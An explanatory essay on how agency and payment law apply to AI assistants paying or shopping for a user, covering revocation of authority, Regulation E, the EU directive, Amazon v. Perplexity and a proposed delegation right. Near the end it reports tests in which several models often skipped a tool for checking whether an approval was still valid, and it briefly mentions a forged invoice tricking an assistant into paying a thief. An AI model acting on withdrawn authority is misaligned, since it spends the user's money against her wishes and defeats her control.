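Actual authority can end without a word from Ana. It ends when the bookkeeper should reasonably conclude from the circumstances that she would no longer agree, so reading the delivery report about the broken parts might be enough. (A credential has no equivalent.) It also ends when she revokes it, but only once he has notice. Apparent authority continues until the third party can no longer reasonably believe in it. What Ana achieves on Wednesday therefore depends on whom she tells:

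| Ana tells | Bookkeeper's actual authority | Apparent authority at the bank | Apparent authority with Acme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bookkeeper | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Only the bank | Continues until he learns of it | Ends | Continues |
| Only Acme | Continues until he learns of it | Continues | Ends |

Suppose Ana tells only the bookkeeper, and he pays Acme anyway. Acme can treat the payment as hers. She has a claim against the bookkeeper, because an agent has a duty to stay within his actual authority, but if he can't repay her, she bears the loss. She can still complain to Acme about the broken parts, since apparent authority determines only whether the payment counts as hers.

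A principal can also be liable for an impression she didn't create. If Ana learns that Acme wrongly believes the bookkeeper may order parts, and she doesn't take reasonable steps to correct the mistake, she may have to compensate Acme for what it spends relying on that belief. The same could happen to someone who sees unexpected orders in an assistant's log and ignores them.

### Payments after a withdrawal

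For electronic payments, more specific rules often decide who bears the loss. In the United States, Regulation E covers transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* classes a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of access to the account, unless she had already notified the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Telling only the person to stop is not enough. Under the official commentary, the consumer is "fully liable" if a family member or co-worker with the device exceeds the authority she gave.

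The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, lets a payer withdraw consent to a payment until the order becomes irrevocable, which is generally when her bank receives it. For a payment scheduled for a later date, she has until the end of the previous business day. If she withdraws consent to a series of payments, any future payment in the series is unauthorised, and her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The cut-off can come earlier if she uses a licensed payment initiation service, a company that sends orders to her bank for her, because she can't revoke an order once she has consented to the company initiating it.

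The directive still governs these payments, although EU negotiators agreed on a replacement in November 2025. The UK kept much the same rules after leaving the EU, so these rules are the closest to Ana's case.

If Ana pays from a personal account and a court treats the assistant like a human helper, the £480 loss would probably fall as follows:

| What happened on Wednesday | Agency law | Regulation E | EU directive |
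|---|---|---|---|
| Ana told only the assistant at 10:12, and the order reached the bank at 10:30 | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ana told the bank at 10:12, and the order reached it at 10:30 | Bank | Bank, unless Ana benefited | Bank |
| The order reached the bank at 10:05, and Ana told the bank at 10:12 | Ana | Ana | Ana |

In the second row, the bank knew about the withdrawal but its payment system kept accepting the token. Making the bank bear that loss gives it a reason to shorten the staleness window. Ana and the bank could still argue over the "benefit" condition under Regulation E. A payment that settles a genuine debt benefits Ana, but they might disagree about whether she owed £480 for broken parts.

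Regulation E also limits what a consumer loses to a thief. According to Wipfli's *Regulation E consumer liability*, her liability can't exceed $50 if she reports a lost or stolen access device within two business days of learning of the loss or theft. If she waits more than 60 days after receiving a statement that shows an unauthorised transfer, she can be liable for later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, the bank can't hold her liable for any amount unless it has already told her about her liability, whom to contact and which days count as business days.

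These limits probably help if somebody gets the assistant's token by fraud and uses it to transfer money, since the commentary treats such transfers as unauthorised. They may not help if a forged invoice tricks the assistant into paying a thief, because Ana gave the assistant access herself and the bank could argue that the exception applies.

Many agents fall outside these consumer rules. Regulation E covers only accounts set up mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and Ana may well pay suppliers from a business account. Under the EU directive, a business and its bank can agree to drop the rules on withdrawing consent. Where the rules don't apply, her contract with the bank matters much more.

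Regulation E also defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and the assistant is neither. A court could treat the company that runs the assistant as the person to whom Ana gave access, or it could treat the assistant as a tool and the payments as her own. In the second case, no payment by the assistant would be unauthorised, even after she had told the bank to stop, because only a transfer by somebody else can count as unauthorised. A court would probably try to avoid that result.

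### When the service refuses the agent

The bank has so far been willing to deal with an assistant, but other services don't want agents at all, even when their users do. In the United States, several disputes over this have depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law that prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company called Power let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. For a promotion, it had messages sent to users' friends through Facebook. Power continued after Facebook formally demanded that it stop, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held Power liable under the CFAA. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the case means that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly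 shared their credentials.

Amazon tried to apply this rule to Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that it didn't allow this. It sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary court order against the Assistant, in March 2026. At the appeal hearing, Stockopedia reports, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers.

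In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit cancelled an injunction against Perplexity on 4 August. Perplexity's Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return. Those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

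This ruling left *Power Ventures* in place. The judges said the earlier decision had assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook, and had focused on whether Power had authorisation. They limited the new ruling to the meaning of "access" on the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as the one gaining access. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

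Where the software runs may therefore matter a great deal. If Ana's assistant works in a browser on her own laptop, her case resembles Comet's. If the company behind it logs in from its own servers with her password, her case looks more like *Power Ventures*. Ana may not know which way her assistant works.

*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) concludes that the court replaced a bad precedent with a better one. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, is less sure in his comments on the same post. He expects courts to look more closely at what agent companies do for their users, with inconsistent results. He also notes that if the users are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon may have claims against them, even though people can't realistically check the terms of every site they visit. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and services need some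 power to keep out hostile software.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. It filed an amended complaint on 21 September, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The question of access could reopen if new evidence shows that Perplexity had more control than the judges understood.

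Amazon had also started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Muse users saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use what people share without seeing their passwords. Even if that is true, Amazon doesn't have to accept the agent. A user's consent may protect an agent's maker from liability under the hacking law, but the service can still refuse the agent's requests.

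### A proposed right to delegate

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that a service's power to refuse agents should have limits. It proposes that account holders have a right to authorise software to act for them, with four restrictions. If Ana authorises an agent, she must be able to revoke its permission. The agent must act as her representative, not as a new account owner, and it can't do anything she couldn't do herself. The right covers only her use of the account, so it doesn't entitle her to an account or give the agent's maker independent access.

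Their argument is economic. Ana spends time teaching an assistant how she works, and its maker spends money adapting it to her bank. If the bank can ban the assistant at will, it can then demand a share of the benefit. Ana and the maker expect this, so they invest less from the start. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

An unrestricted right for users would reduce that problem, but agent makers would then spend too little on safety. They don't bear all of the harm when a badly made agent overloads a service or exposes other people's data.

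Zhang and Xu therefore prefer "certified delegation", in which an agent would have to meet requirements such as clear authorisation, revocability, audit records, limits on its request rate and careful use of data. A service couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is software, but could block one that failed the requirements. This arrangement does better in their simulations than control by either side alone, though the numbers are illustrative and not estimated from real disputes. In their model, more platform control is better where privacy or harm to third parties matters most.

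Certification could ease one part of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Perplexity's Comet browser didn't send a label telling Amazon that a user had activated an agent, and such a label would have let Amazon block it. An agent has a reason not to identify itself if it expects to be banned for doing so. If certification protected it from arbitrary exclusion, it could identify itself safely, and Amazon would get the information it wants. Much would depend on who sets the standard, because a large service could push for requirements that only its own agent can easily meet, while a lax certifier would let unsafe agents through.

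### Where software differs from a human agent

Apparent authority applies fairly well to software. It depends on what Ana did and what the bank or Acme reasonably believed, so the assistant's state of mind doesn't matter. If Ana connects an assistant to her account and lets it deal with Acme for months, Acme has much the same reason to trust it as it would have to trust a bookkeeper.

Actual authority is harder to apply. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. A 2000 US law on electronic signatures does allow an "electronic agent" to take part in forming a contract, provided its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This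 condition leaves open when an action is attributable to Ana.

Actual authority also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, which has no settled meaning for a language model. A court could ask what a careful bookkeeper would have concluded from the same information. That seems more workable than asking what the company running the assistant knew, since the company may never have seen Ana's messages. The court would still have to decide what information counts. Suppose the delivery report was in a folder that the assistant could open but didn't, and a careful bookkeeper might have looked there. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, several models had a tool for checking whether an approval was still valid and often didn't use it.

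A similar difficulty arises because revoking actual authority takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. Ana's message might reach the assistant's server on Wednesday morning but not enter the model's context until the afternoon, or it might enter the context and drop out again during a long session. A bookkeeper who forgets an instruction has still received it, and a court would probably say the same of the assistant if the message had dropped out of its context. It is less clear whether the assistant has notice while the message is only on the server. Ana would be wise to tell the bank as well, since the payment rules depend on what she told it.

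In practice, human and software agents differ most after something has gone wrong. A human agent owes Ana duties of loyalty and obedience, and she can sue him if he breaches them. She can't sue the assistant, so she has to claim against the company that supplies it, whose terms may limit what it owes her. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds. Delegation makes it even harder for Ana to recover her losses. Under the Restatement, an agent who appoints a subagent with permission is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If Ana's assistant passes the job to a payment agent from another company, the assistant can't take that responsibility, and Ana may have no contract with the other company.
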